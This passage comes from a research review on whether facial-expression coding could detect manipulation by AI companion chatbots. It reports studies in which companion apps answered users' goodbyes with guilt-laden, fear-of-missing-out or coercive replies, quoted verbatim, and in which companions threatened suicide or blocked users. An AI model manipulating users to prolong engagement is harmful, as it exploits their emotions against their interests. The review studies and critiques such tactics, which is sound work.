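Software can also record permanent facial features as movement. For *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults*, Miyayama, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people aged 65 or over to look at a cross for a minute and keep their minds clear. They excluded five because glasses or hair hid their eyebrows. In the rest, OpenFace 2.0 reported AU1 and AU15, two of the three units in the usual prototype for sadness, in roughly nine frames out of ten. Wrinkles and drooping mouth corners are a likely explanation, though some of the movements may have been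 real.

Checking the software by hand does not fully solve the problem. *From Deception to Perception* (2025) used deepfakes to study bias in judgements of pain, and found that online raters gave white faces higher scores than Black faces for AU4, AU7 and AU9. They also scored older faces higher than young ones. Trained FACS coders may be less biased, but a researcher should test that before treating their codes as the standard.

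### Scoring people against themselves

Many of these differences raise or lower a person's scores in every recording. A researcher can remove such a shift by filming the person during a neutral period and comparing later scores with it:

z = (score − person's mean) ÷ person's standard deviation

The correction subtracts the person's mean score during the neutral period, then divides by their standard deviation from the same period. The result is how far a score lies from the person's usual level, in units of their usual variation.

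Suppose Ana has a heavy brow that the software scores as a slight frown, and Ben has a smooth one. Both read the same message, and the software rates AU4 from 0 to 5.

| | Resting mean | Standard deviation | Score after the message | Calculation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | (1.8 − 1.2) ÷ 0.3 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 | 2 |

A detector with a fixed threshold of 1.0 would flag Ana even at rest and miss Ben's reaction. Measured against their personal baselines, both reacted about equally strongly. Ana's resting score is realistic, since Miyayama and colleagues' participants averaged a little over 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

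The neutral period should resemble the later conversation as closely as possible. Reading can itself lower the brow, so reading neutral messages in the same app, chair and light would be a better baseline than looking at a cross for a minute. A few minutes may be enough to capture how much a face moves. In *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, scores for amount of movement in the first five minutes of a conversation correlated at 0.91 with scores for the whole conversation, and scores for variety of movement correlated at 0.70. The whole conversation included those five minutes, which raises both correlations somewhat.

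The formula also assumes that a mean and a standard deviation describe a person's scores well, which is doubtful for AU4. The AU4 score was exactly zero in about a third of Miyayama and colleagues' frames. If someone's score is zero throughout the neutral period, the standard deviation is zero and z is undefined. If a very still person has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a brief rise to 0.15 gives a z of 5, though it may be only software noise. Researchers can set a minimum standard deviation, or report what share of the person's neutral scores the new score exceeds.

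Subtracting a person's mean score removes a constant error, such as a crease that always adds 1.0 to AU4, but not a difference in how sensitive the software is to movement on each face. Suppose two people make the same frown, but the software adds 0.6 to one score and 0.3 to the other because it detects movement less well on that face. If random software noise gives both people a resting standard deviation of 0.2, their z scores are 3 and 1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation would correct this only if the resting variation came from real movements, which the software would underestimate by the same proportion as the frown.

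Taati and colleagues show that gaps between groups can remain even with a personal baseline. They tested a pain detector that compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person. Its AUC was 0.73 for young faces and 0.66 for old ones, and 0.75 for women and 0.67 for men.

### What a baseline cannot repair

A personal baseline can't correct for strong feelings that don't show on the face. If a message deeply hurts Ben but his AU4 stays at his baseline of 0.2, his z is zero, the same as if he had felt nothing. The formula only rescales movement, so it can't detect a feeling that produces none. Depression, Parkinson's disease, botulinum toxin and ordinary reserve can all keep feelings from showing.

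A person may also be in an unusual mood during the neutral period. Suppose Ben sets up the detector just after a quarrel, when his AU4 averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The message that should have given him a z of 2 now gives him a z of 0. On a calm evening, his ordinary resting face would score −1.3, which might look like relief. This could happen often if people turn to companions when they are upset. Asking users how they feel before recording, and recording on several days, would reduce the risk.

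Using the conversation itself as the baseline could also hide part of a person's reaction if they are upset from start to finish. OpenFace has a "dynamic" mode that adjusts to each person from the video it is analysing, and a "static" mode that does not. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* found the static mode more accurate on posed expressions. One possible reason is that a clip filled with a single expression contains too little neutral footage, so the adjustment removes part of the expression.

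Baselines also go out of date. People's scores for amount of movement correlated at only 0.55 with their scores four months or more later, so the earlier scores accounted for about 30% of the variance in the later ones. Scores can shift when a person's mood lifts, their medication changes, botulinum toxin wears off or they buy new glasses. The obvious remedy is to record a new baseline every week or so.

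But the companion may by then have influenced the new baseline. Suppose it makes Ben slightly more anxious each week, and his resting AU4 rises by 0.1 a week while his standard deviation stays at 0.2. His z is never more than 0.5 when compared with the previous week, which is too low for a sensible detector to flag, but after six weeks it reaches 3 compared with his original baseline. Steady flattery could also go undetected if the user's neutral face gradually came to include a faint smile.

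Researchers could record a baseline before Ben first uses the companion and keep it to compare with recent ones, filming each while he reads something unrelated, such as the weather forecast. They would then see that his resting brow had drifted, but would still have to find out whether the cause was the companion, a bad month at work, or a new desk lamp.

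## What do manipulative companion messages make users feel?

A researcher can use a personal baseline to show that Ben frowned more than usual, but still needs to know which feelings manipulative messages tend to produce. The best evidence comes from when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps announce that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay.

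### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps. They opened new accounts or fresh conversations, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
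| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Implies that the user needs permission to go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

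The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted under two tactics.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, produced none. The overall figure is 37.4% without Flourish and would be 31% with it. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas recalls that the team had expected a much lower number.

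These rates describe short first conversations with a chatbot. Regular users might receive such replies more or less often. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a possessive reply may sometimes come from a character's persona rather than from a company's plan to keep people talking, though the user would read the same words in either case.

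### What kept people talking

To test the effects of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called "Jessie" on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a ready-made goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. The figures below are averages of what participants did after the reply.

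| Jessie's reply | Tactic | Messages | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | None (control) | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
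| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

Every tactic scored higher than the control on all three measures. The fear-of-missing-out reply drew nearly 16 times as many messages as the control. The "14-fold" figure in the Harvard Gazette seems to be the increase relative to the control (3.37 ÷ 0.23, or about 14.7). Responses varied widely around the averages. For coercive restraint, the standard deviation of the time spent was 125 seconds, about twice the mean, so many people must have left quickly while a few stayed for several minutes.

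The fear-of-missing-out reply also has a built-in advantage because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back. The control reply closes the conversation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the manipulative content from the effect of leaving something unsaid.

### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment or guilt

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and eager to continue for fun they had felt just after Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through a particular feeling:

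effect through a feeling = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the message raises the feeling compared with the control, and *b* is how much more people engage for each extra point of that feeling, among those who saw the same message. If a message raises curiosity by 15 points and each point goes with two extra seconds of chat, curiosity accounts for 30 seconds of the effect.

Anger accounted for part of the effect of all five tactics on how many messages and words users wrote, but none of the effect on how long they stayed. Angry users seem to have written back briefly to object. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on all three measures. Emotional neglect had a negative effect through curiosity, perhaps because the chatbot seemed needy and put people off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for any of the effects.

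A follow-up with 1,160 people compared only the fear-of-missing-out reply and the control, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The length of the chat did not affect how long people stayed. The tactic raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, but enjoyment was about 57 with or without it.

However, curiosity explained only a small part of the behaviour. In the follow-up, it accounted for about six or seven seconds and about 0.3 messages. The same reply had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages in the main experiment. Its standardised effect was similar in both studies, which would make curiosity responsible for less than a tenth of the effect. Politeness, habit and the unfinished exchange, none of which requires a strong feeling, may account for much of the rest.

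The mediation results are also weaker evidence than the differences in behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people rated after they had finished chatting. Someone who had stayed for eight minutes may have concluded from this that they had been curious.

Whether these messages make users feel guilty probably depends on the setting. De Freitas and colleagues doubted that people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had used for 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker interviewed people who had dated their chatbots for months, and some felt responsible for them. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. The student whose companion raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it wrote back immediately to ask why it was worried. Another participant, who was deleting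 her app because her exams were over, began to doubt her decision during the farewell.

### What people typed back

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each tactic, and coded how people responded. One conversation could fall into several categories.

| Tactic | Curious | Polite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | 100% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Premature exit | 10.6% | 55.3% | 6.4% |
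| Pressure to respond | 23.9% | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| Emotional neglect | 2.1% | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Coercive restraint | 13.0% | 43.5% | 32.6% |

The percentages imply 46 to 49 usable conversations per tactic, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is large enough to take seriously. Everyone who kept talking after the fear-of-missing-out reply showed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to tell them, and only two people objected. After coercive restraint, about a third objected, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

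Across the tactics, 42.8% of people replied politely and 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie, an AI companion, pleaded with one person, they reassured it and told it to take care of itself. Another person, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. Polite replies and polite smiles can both conceal discomfort.

The coding covered only people who sent at least one more message. The true rate of negative reactions could be higher if many of the others closed the chat in disgust, or lower if most of them did not care.

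People can recognise a fear-of-missing-out message as manipulative when asked to judge it. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange instead of taking part in one, and rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. But the fear-of-missing-out reply made them no more inclined to stop using the app. Their intention to quit averaged 43 on a 100-point scale after that reply and 46 after the neutral one, compared with 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after coercive restraint. According to *The Prompt* (2026), an HBS AI Institute summary of the same research, people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity, which would mean the tactic works best on people who don't notice it.

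### What a camera might record

De Freitas and colleagues measured words, time and ratings, not faces. If users' facial expressions matched their typed replies, a displeasure detector would detect the most displeasure with coercive restraint and emotional neglect, and the least with fear of missing out, which kept people chatting longest. Emotional neglect drew the second-highest rate of objections but kept people chatting for the shortest time, so the size of a negative reaction would be a poor guide to how well a tactic worked.

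The table below lists hypotheses, not findings, about users' facial responses to each tactic. They are based on what participants typed and on the usual links between action units and emotions.

| Tactic | Possible feeling | Hypothesised facial response | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | Curiosity | AU1+2 (raised brows), perhaps AU5 (raised upper lids) | Surprise, or looking up from the keyboard |
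| Premature exit | Mild pleasure, or a wish to be polite | Brief AU12 (lip corner puller) | Any friendly goodbye |
| Pressure to respond | Surprise, then annoyance | AU1+2, then AU4 (brow lowerer) with AU24 (lip pressor) | Trying to remember the question |
| Emotional neglect | Guilt, pity or irritation | AU1+4 with lowered gaze, or AU4+24 | An earlier bad mood, or looking down to type |
| Coercive restraint | Anger, disgust or amusement | 4+7+23, AU10 (upper lip raiser), or AU12 | Enjoying the role-play |
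| Ignoring the goodbye | Impatience | AU4 or AU14 (dimpler), or no change | A slow connection |

The prediction for curiosity is especially uncertain because researchers have not established a facial pattern for curiosity or guilt. The row for coercive restraint allows for a scowl, a raised lip or a smile, so almost any reaction would seem to confirm the prediction. Participants did respond in such different ways, but a researcher would have to choose one prediction before looking at the recordings.

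Software detects smiles much better than frowns or raised brows, so it might detect a polite smile at "You're leaving already?" but miss the raised brows that the most effective tactic is predicted to cause.

Even a test that detected curiosity perfectly would not identify manipulation, because a companion might say "one more thing" just to remind its user about a doctor's appointment.

### When the influence feels good

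Farewell tactics act within seconds, while flattery and intimacy may take weeks to change what someone does. Many of the flattering or intimate messages are pleasant. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to use the flattering model again. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that it "felt good to have someone validate my feelings". She turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to agree with her.

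The same woman's companion, which questioned her love each morning, also steered nearly every topic towards sex, which frustrated her. It accused her of being unfaithful because of a male student in a scene they were acting out. She was still in the relationship when she spoke to the researchers. A camera could have recorded pleasure, worry and annoyance on her face within a week, but none of these alone would have shown everything the companion was doing to her.

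Some episodes were unpleasant. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was so frightened that she became wary of trying another AI relationship. Another participant's companion blocked her during arguments, which distressed her. She used up her free messages winning him back, so she had to pay the company to continue. These accounts are examples of what users can feel, but we can't tell from them how often users feel it. They come from 16 people, a few of whom the researchers found through public posts about their relationships, and they rely partly on memory.

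### Liking less and wanting more

The most informative experiment on gradual influence separates liking a chatbot from wanting it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, and assigned them at random. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

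The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Average difference | How it developed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | The lift faded |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for relationship-seeking versions |
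| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for relationship-seeking versions |

People therefore enjoyed the warm versions less as time went on, yet became sadder about parting from them. Their reported intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about six points higher. After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health. A moderately warm version was the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off.

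Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependence. Random changes in ratings could account for some of these cases, so the comparison between randomly assigned versions is stronger evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, about one more did for every 11 people.

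These findings show that a chatbot's style can change what people want without making them enjoy it more. They don't prove manipulation, because warmth is not deceptive in itself and the researchers did not give the chatbot a hidden aim.

A smile is at best a sign of liking. If a user smiles at 30% of a companion's messages in the first week and 15% in the fourth, they may be losing interest and about to delete the app, or they may want it more while enjoying it less. The facial record would be the same in both cases. A researcher could learn more by checking how often the user opens the app and asking how they feel when they can't.

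Distress at parting can also lead a detector to flag the wrong chatbot. At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for each of the other versions. A detector that looked for sad faces during the goodbye might have flagged the version that had done least to form a bond.

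### Months of use

Other long-term studies give less consistent results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

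Participants chose how long to talk, though, so something else may have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but without a comparison group that had no chatbot, it is unclear whether the chatbot was responsible. Most people were not very dependent, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversations, but they used different comparisons. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, personal conversations were associated with less dependence than conversations on topics people chose themselves, which could also be personal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, they were associated with more reliance than debates about British politics.

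*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged with chatbots reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. The associations through in-person time were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so unhappiness may have led users to withdraw from people and talk to chatbots instead.

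Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern of use can be harmful even when no single exchange is. If they are right, facial coding may not detect the influence in a user's reaction to any one message. For example, a companion that is pleasant to talk to every evening might gradually replace a weekly dinner with friends, and the user's face would show only enjoyment during the conversations.

*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team that studies companion conversations to find the right moment to intervene before an attachment becomes unhealthy. Early warning signs are hard to identify because attachments form gradually. Private conversations are also hard to obtain, so the team works from court documents and simulated users.

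### What one reaction could show

A single facial reaction could at most help show how a user felt about a particular message at that moment, not whether the user now trusts the companion more than they did last month, sees friends less often or thinks about the companion at work.

Users' feelings may be most revealing when they are about to lose the companion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting increased mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes users who grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Someone who cries at such an update has probably become attached, and a camera might record that reaction clearly. The recording would not show whether the attachment grew from months of pleas that made the user feel guilty or from conversations the user freely chose and enjoyed.

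## What have studies of faces during chatbot use and persuasion found?

We found no study that scored users' action units while a companion or other chatbot sent them manipulative and non-manipulative messages. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* had two raters judge which farewells were manipulative, and their agreement coefficient was at least 0.91 on every app, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experiments that followed did not record faces. Other researchers have recorded faces while people dealt with chatbots, animated characters, robots or advertisements, but they did not compare manipulative messages with honest ones.

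*In the shades of the uncanny valley* (Ciechanowski, Przegalinska and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the earlier experiments on how people react to chatbots, including the unease that almost-human machines can cause. The project combined EMG and other bodily measures with questionnaires, some of them about people's willingness to work with a bot. The questionnaires covered the bot as a whole, whereas a test for manipulation has to compare particular messages.

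### Filming people who confide in a chatbot

*Using Nonverbal Cues in Empathic Multi-Modal LLM-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) is the study most like a filmed companion chat. In it, 200 people used their own devices to type to a supportive chatbot built on GPT-4o. Each person had two conversations of five to ten minutes, one about a difficult experience at work or university and one about a difficult encounter with a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned them to four versions of the chatbot. The ratings below are medians on a scale from 0 to 100.

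| Version | What the chatbot received | How empathic it seemed | "Clearly recognized my facial expressions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The user's messages | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Placebo | The messages only, though users believed it could also read their faces | 78.6 | 53.8 |
| Face | The messages and a description of the user's face | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Face and initiative | The same, and it could speak up when the user went quiet | 82.2 | 69.2 |

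The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The placebo group's chatbot received no information about their faces, yet they rated it 54 out of 100 for recognising their expressions. That was not significantly lower than the 61 for the version that used people's faces only when answering their messages, but it was significantly lower than the 69 for the version that could also speak unprompted. Users may therefore find it hard to tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether it is reading their face.

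Each time a user sent a message, the app saved the previous four seconds of video at five frames per second. Another model, GPT-4o mini, described the user's expression and rated it for several categories. For the typical user, it found contemplation in 94–100% of messages and a neutral expression in 88–100%, depending on the version. It found sadness in 55–70%, happiness in 16–20% and anger in 3–11%. One message could count in several categories because the researchers treated a category as present even if it scored only 0.01.

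These labels are weak evidence because nobody checked them against a human coder, and the same model had correctly labeled only 36–44% of short test videos. Still, one would expect people to look blank or thoughtful while typing. The participants rated the emotions the conversation stirred up at 53–62 out of 100, so they seem to have felt moderately strong emotions without showing much.

The timing is a bigger problem for studying manipulation. The recordings cover the four seconds before a user presses "send", when the user is finishing a message and any reaction to the chatbot's last reply may have faded. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that future systems could also record users as they read a reply, which is the relevant moment for this purpose.

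Giving the chatbot facial descriptions led it to use fewer emotional words and a less negative tone, perhaps because many of the faces were neutral and it responded with restraint. If so, a user who is upset but has a still face, as some people with depression do, might get a cooler reply from a chatbot with a camera than from one without.

This study probably gives a fair idea of how little people's faces move in an ordinary typed conversation. It is weaker evidence about how they move when someone says goodbye to a companion they have used for six months, because the participants had never used this chatbot before, they were being paid, and those with cameras had just seen a preview of their own faces. About half of them still thanked the chatbot, so people can be polite to a machine after only ten minutes with it.

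### Giving a chatbot the user's expression

In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) connected FaceReader to a DeepSeek chatbot. FaceReader estimated valence, arousal and emotion categories from the user's face, and the system added short-term averages of these to the chatbot's instructions. In a trial with five people, the chatbot worked the information into coherent replies, though it was sometimes long-winded and some of its suggestions did not fit. A trial this small can show that the parts work together, but not how people respond to the system.

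Stacchio and colleagues also describe an experiment by Arjmand and colleagues that seems to contradict the null result for empathy. A humanoid robot, partly controlled by a hidden person, interviewed 18 people about times they had been in pain. People found the robot more empathic and trustworthy when it responded to their words and expressions than when it gave only neutral acknowledgements. But the neutral robot offered no sympathy, whereas all four of Schmidmaier and colleagues' chatbots were sympathetic in their text. The robot experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seeing people's faces rather than from being kind to them.

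*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) describes the only one of these systems that gave the chatbot action units instead of emotion labels. Software estimated eight action units from a video of a student and turned them into phrases. An AU12 score of 1.7, for example, became "moderately smiles". AI tutors built on three leading models received these phrases along with the conversation. For all three models, human raters judged these tutors more responsive to the student's face than tutors given only the text.

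However, a language model played each student and chose from clips of people imitating set expressions, so no face in the study was reacting to anything the tutor had said. The raters' task also favoured the tutors with facial information, because a tutor that has read "knits eyebrows" can mention confusion without guessing. The study shows that action units can steer a chatbot's replies, but it does not show that they reveal how those replies affect a person.

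Giving the chatbot data on the user's facial expressions would also complicate an experiment on manipulation. A frown would change the chatbot's next message, so two users who started with the same plea would soon be reading different conversations. To measure the effect of a particular message, a researcher would have to record the user's face without sending the data to the chatbot. A company could use the same feedback to learn which pleas work on which users.

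### Characters that smile or frown back

Some companions have an animated face, and people tend to imitate the faces they see. Kroczek and Mühlberger (2025), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the interactive exchange of facial emotional expressions*, tested how this imitation works in an exchange. Participants smiled, frowned or kept a neutral face while looking at an animated character, which then showed one of the same three expressions. The researchers had usable EMG recordings from 37 people.

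The character's smile produced more activity in the smiling muscle than its frown did, but the difference was clear only when the participant had smiled first (*d* = 0.57). Here *d* is the average difference within a person, divided by how much that difference varies between people. When the participant had started with a neutral face, *d* was 0.33, which was not statistically significant in a sample this size but could still be real. When the participant had frowned first, *d* was 0.03, which is practically zero.

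Participants' facial muscles took several seconds to settle after an expression, so the researchers subtracted the activity they had recorded when the character stayed neutral. In a fast conversation with an AI companion, a smile at one message could likewise still be fading when the next arrives. To correct for this, researchers would have to subtract the response to a comparable message without the plea.

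A follow-up study, *Communicative Social Intentions Modulate Emotional Mimicry Responses* (Kroczek, Frank and colleagues, 2025), came closer to typed chat. In it, 68 people pressed a key to send the character a happy, neutral or angry emoji, and the character then smiled or frowned at them. The table compares participants' reactions after they sent a happy emoji with those after they sent an angry one.

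| What the character did | Muscle response after sending a happy emoji | How the exchange felt after sending a happy emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Smiled | More smiling-muscle activity (*d* = 0.35) | More pleasant (*d* = 0.72) |
| Frowned | More brow-muscle activity (*d* = 0.34) | Less pleasant (*d* = 0.52) |

If the differences between people follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.35 means that about 64% of participants showed the effect and 36% showed none or the opposite, even after averaging about 20 trials of each kind and using electrodes instead of a camera. The ratings separated the conditions better, although participants gave only four for each kind of trial. Some participants may have given the ratings they thought were expected, but the comparison still suggests that asking people is more sensitive than measuring their faces.

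The student's case resembles the condition in which participants sent a happy emoji and got a frown, because he had sent his companion a friendly question and received something like a reproach. His lowered brow could therefore be a reaction to the mismatch, without any guilt. The same plea may also produce different faces depending on what the user wrote just before it, so an experimenter would have to keep that earlier message constant or record it.

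Kroczek and colleagues also found that pressing the key for a happy emoji activated the smiling muscle, and pressing the key for an angry one activated the brow, although nobody had asked participants to move their faces. Someone who types "haha" or a heart may therefore smile because of their own message rather than the companion's. Researchers would be especially likely to confuse the two causes if they recorded only the seconds before the user sent each message.

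The imitation probably doesn't happen with text, because a text message has no face to copy. But if a companion has an avatar that smiles while it flatters the user, the user's AU12 (lip corner puller) may be partly a copy of the avatar's smile. An experimenter could check this by showing the same smile with a neutral sentence.

People can look emotional while doing a mental task, even without a character to imitate. *Is It Me or the Robot?* recorded the action units of 13 people during a cognitive task, with and without a robot present. Without the robot, AU1 (inner brow raiser), AU15 (lip corner depressor) and AU20 (lip stretcher) each appeared roughly half the time, while AU12 was mostly absent. The researchers ruled out fear because the task was not frightening, and thought sadness or surprise more likely. Concentration would explain the pattern at least as well, and so would software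 that mistakes the resting shape of a face for movement. A companion user thinking about what to write could show the same action units and be misread as sad.

### Speaking to someone on a screen

Video calls between humans are the nearest comparison for companions that people talk to aloud. Marx, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, paired 104 people and had them take turns describing recent events that had made them angry, happy or sad. Software scored both faces throughout, and everyone rated their feelings after each round.

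Speakers and listeners both felt angriest during the angry story and saddest during the sad one. But the software detected anger or sadness in their faces less than 3% of the time, whatever the story was about. It detected joy 59% of the time in speakers and 53% in listeners. Speakers showed less joy during sad stories, but they did not show significantly less during angry stories than during happy ones.

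Software detects frowns poorly, which may partly explain this. It detects smiles much better, so the smiling during angry stories is harder to dismiss, even allowing for mouth movements from speech. People probably smiled to be pleasant to their partner, or because they could already laugh about what had happened.

Someone talking to a voice with no face has less reason to be pleasant. But Fridlund's experiments suggest that even an imagined companion can make people smile, so it is uncertain how much of this courtesy would disappear. If most of it remained, a detector that looked for angry or sad faces during a spoken conversation would miss many people who would readily say they felt that way.

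Marx and colleagues also checked whether partners smiled together. On average, both faces showed joy 47.5% of the time, counting delays of up to five seconds between them. When the researchers randomly shuffled each person's video frames, the figure was still 46.6%, so nearly all the overlap came from both partners smiling a lot. A user who smiles often will likewise often smile just after a companion's flattery, so a researcher has to subtract the smiles that would have occurred anyway.

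### What a face adds to a rating

Advertisements are meant to change what people want, so they resemble a companion's influence more closely than an animated frown does. Psychologists began looking for signs of persuasion in the face in the 1970s, when John Cacioppo and Richard Petty recorded the electrical activity of students' facial muscles (EMG) while the students listened to arguments. The activity differed between arguments the students welcomed and those they opposed. These messages were verbal, like a companion's, but whether someone likes an argument doesn't show whether it persuaded them.

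The best modern figures come from Höfling and Alpers (2023), in *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*. They showed each of 219 people eight commercials from a set of 64 while a webcam filmed their faces in even light. FaceReader scored 20 action units, adjusted to each person's neutral face. Viewers rated how much joy they felt and how much they liked the advertisement. Before and after watching, they also rated the brand and how likely they were to buy from it.

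The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the statistical models explained, first with earlier ratings alone and then with action units added. For example, the model for brand liking used people's ratings of joy and of the advertisement. The ranges cover two summaries of facial movement, the average and the peak.

| What the model predicted | Ratings alone | Ratings and action units | Added by the face |
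|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the advertisement | 44.5% | 45.5–45.7% | 1.0–1.2 points |
| Change in liking the brand | 14.1% | 14.2–14.6% | 0.1–0.5 points |
| Change in intention to buy | 26.2% | 26.3–27.5% | 0.1–1.3 points |

Höfling and Alpers conclude that faces have predictive value beyond self-report. This is true in the statistical sense, since a few action units still had predictive value once the ratings were in the model. A strong peak in AU4 (brow lowerer), for instance, was associated with a less favourable change in brand liking. But facial data never added more than 1.3 percentage points, so a researcher who had already asked people what they felt would have learned very little more by filming them.

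The comparison somewhat favours the ratings over action units. The same people gave all the ratings on similar nine-point scales within one session, and they may have tried to be consistent, which would make one rating a good predictor of another. Action units might better predict later behaviour, such as buying the product or reopening the app, but the study did not measure behaviour.

Without the ratings, the models with action units explained 37% of the variation in joy, about 25% in liking the advertisement, and 3–6% in the two changes. Even these figures overstate how much facial expressions explained, because the models also included the person's gender and which commercial they were watching.

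In averages for each commercial, smiling (AU12) correlated strongly with joy (0.71), weakly with liking the commercial (0.28), and hardly at all with wanting to buy (0.04). Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap between liking a chatbot and wanting it. A camera pointed at a companion user would probably detect amusement best, and amusement may have little to do with whether the companion is changing what the user does.

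More smiling does not reliably mean more influence, either. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* (Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which people were most eager to buy after advertisements that made them smile a moderate amount. They were less eager after very funny or dull ones.

Höfling and Alpers also dropped eight action units because their scores barely varied during the commercials. These included AU1 and AU2, which raise the brows, as one might expect a user to do when curious about a companion's "one more thing". The commercials were award-winning films with music and actors. If they did not raise viewers' brows enough for FaceReader to register it, a line of text is unlikely to. The commercials also caused little anger or sadness, so the study is a poor guide to how well action units would track the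 distress that a guilt-laden plea might cause.

Höfling and Alpers worked in better conditions than companion users would have at home. They excluded people with glasses from the start, but still had to discard data from 38 of their 257 volunteers (15%) because the software could not track their faces properly.

### Predicting the choice and skipping the feeling

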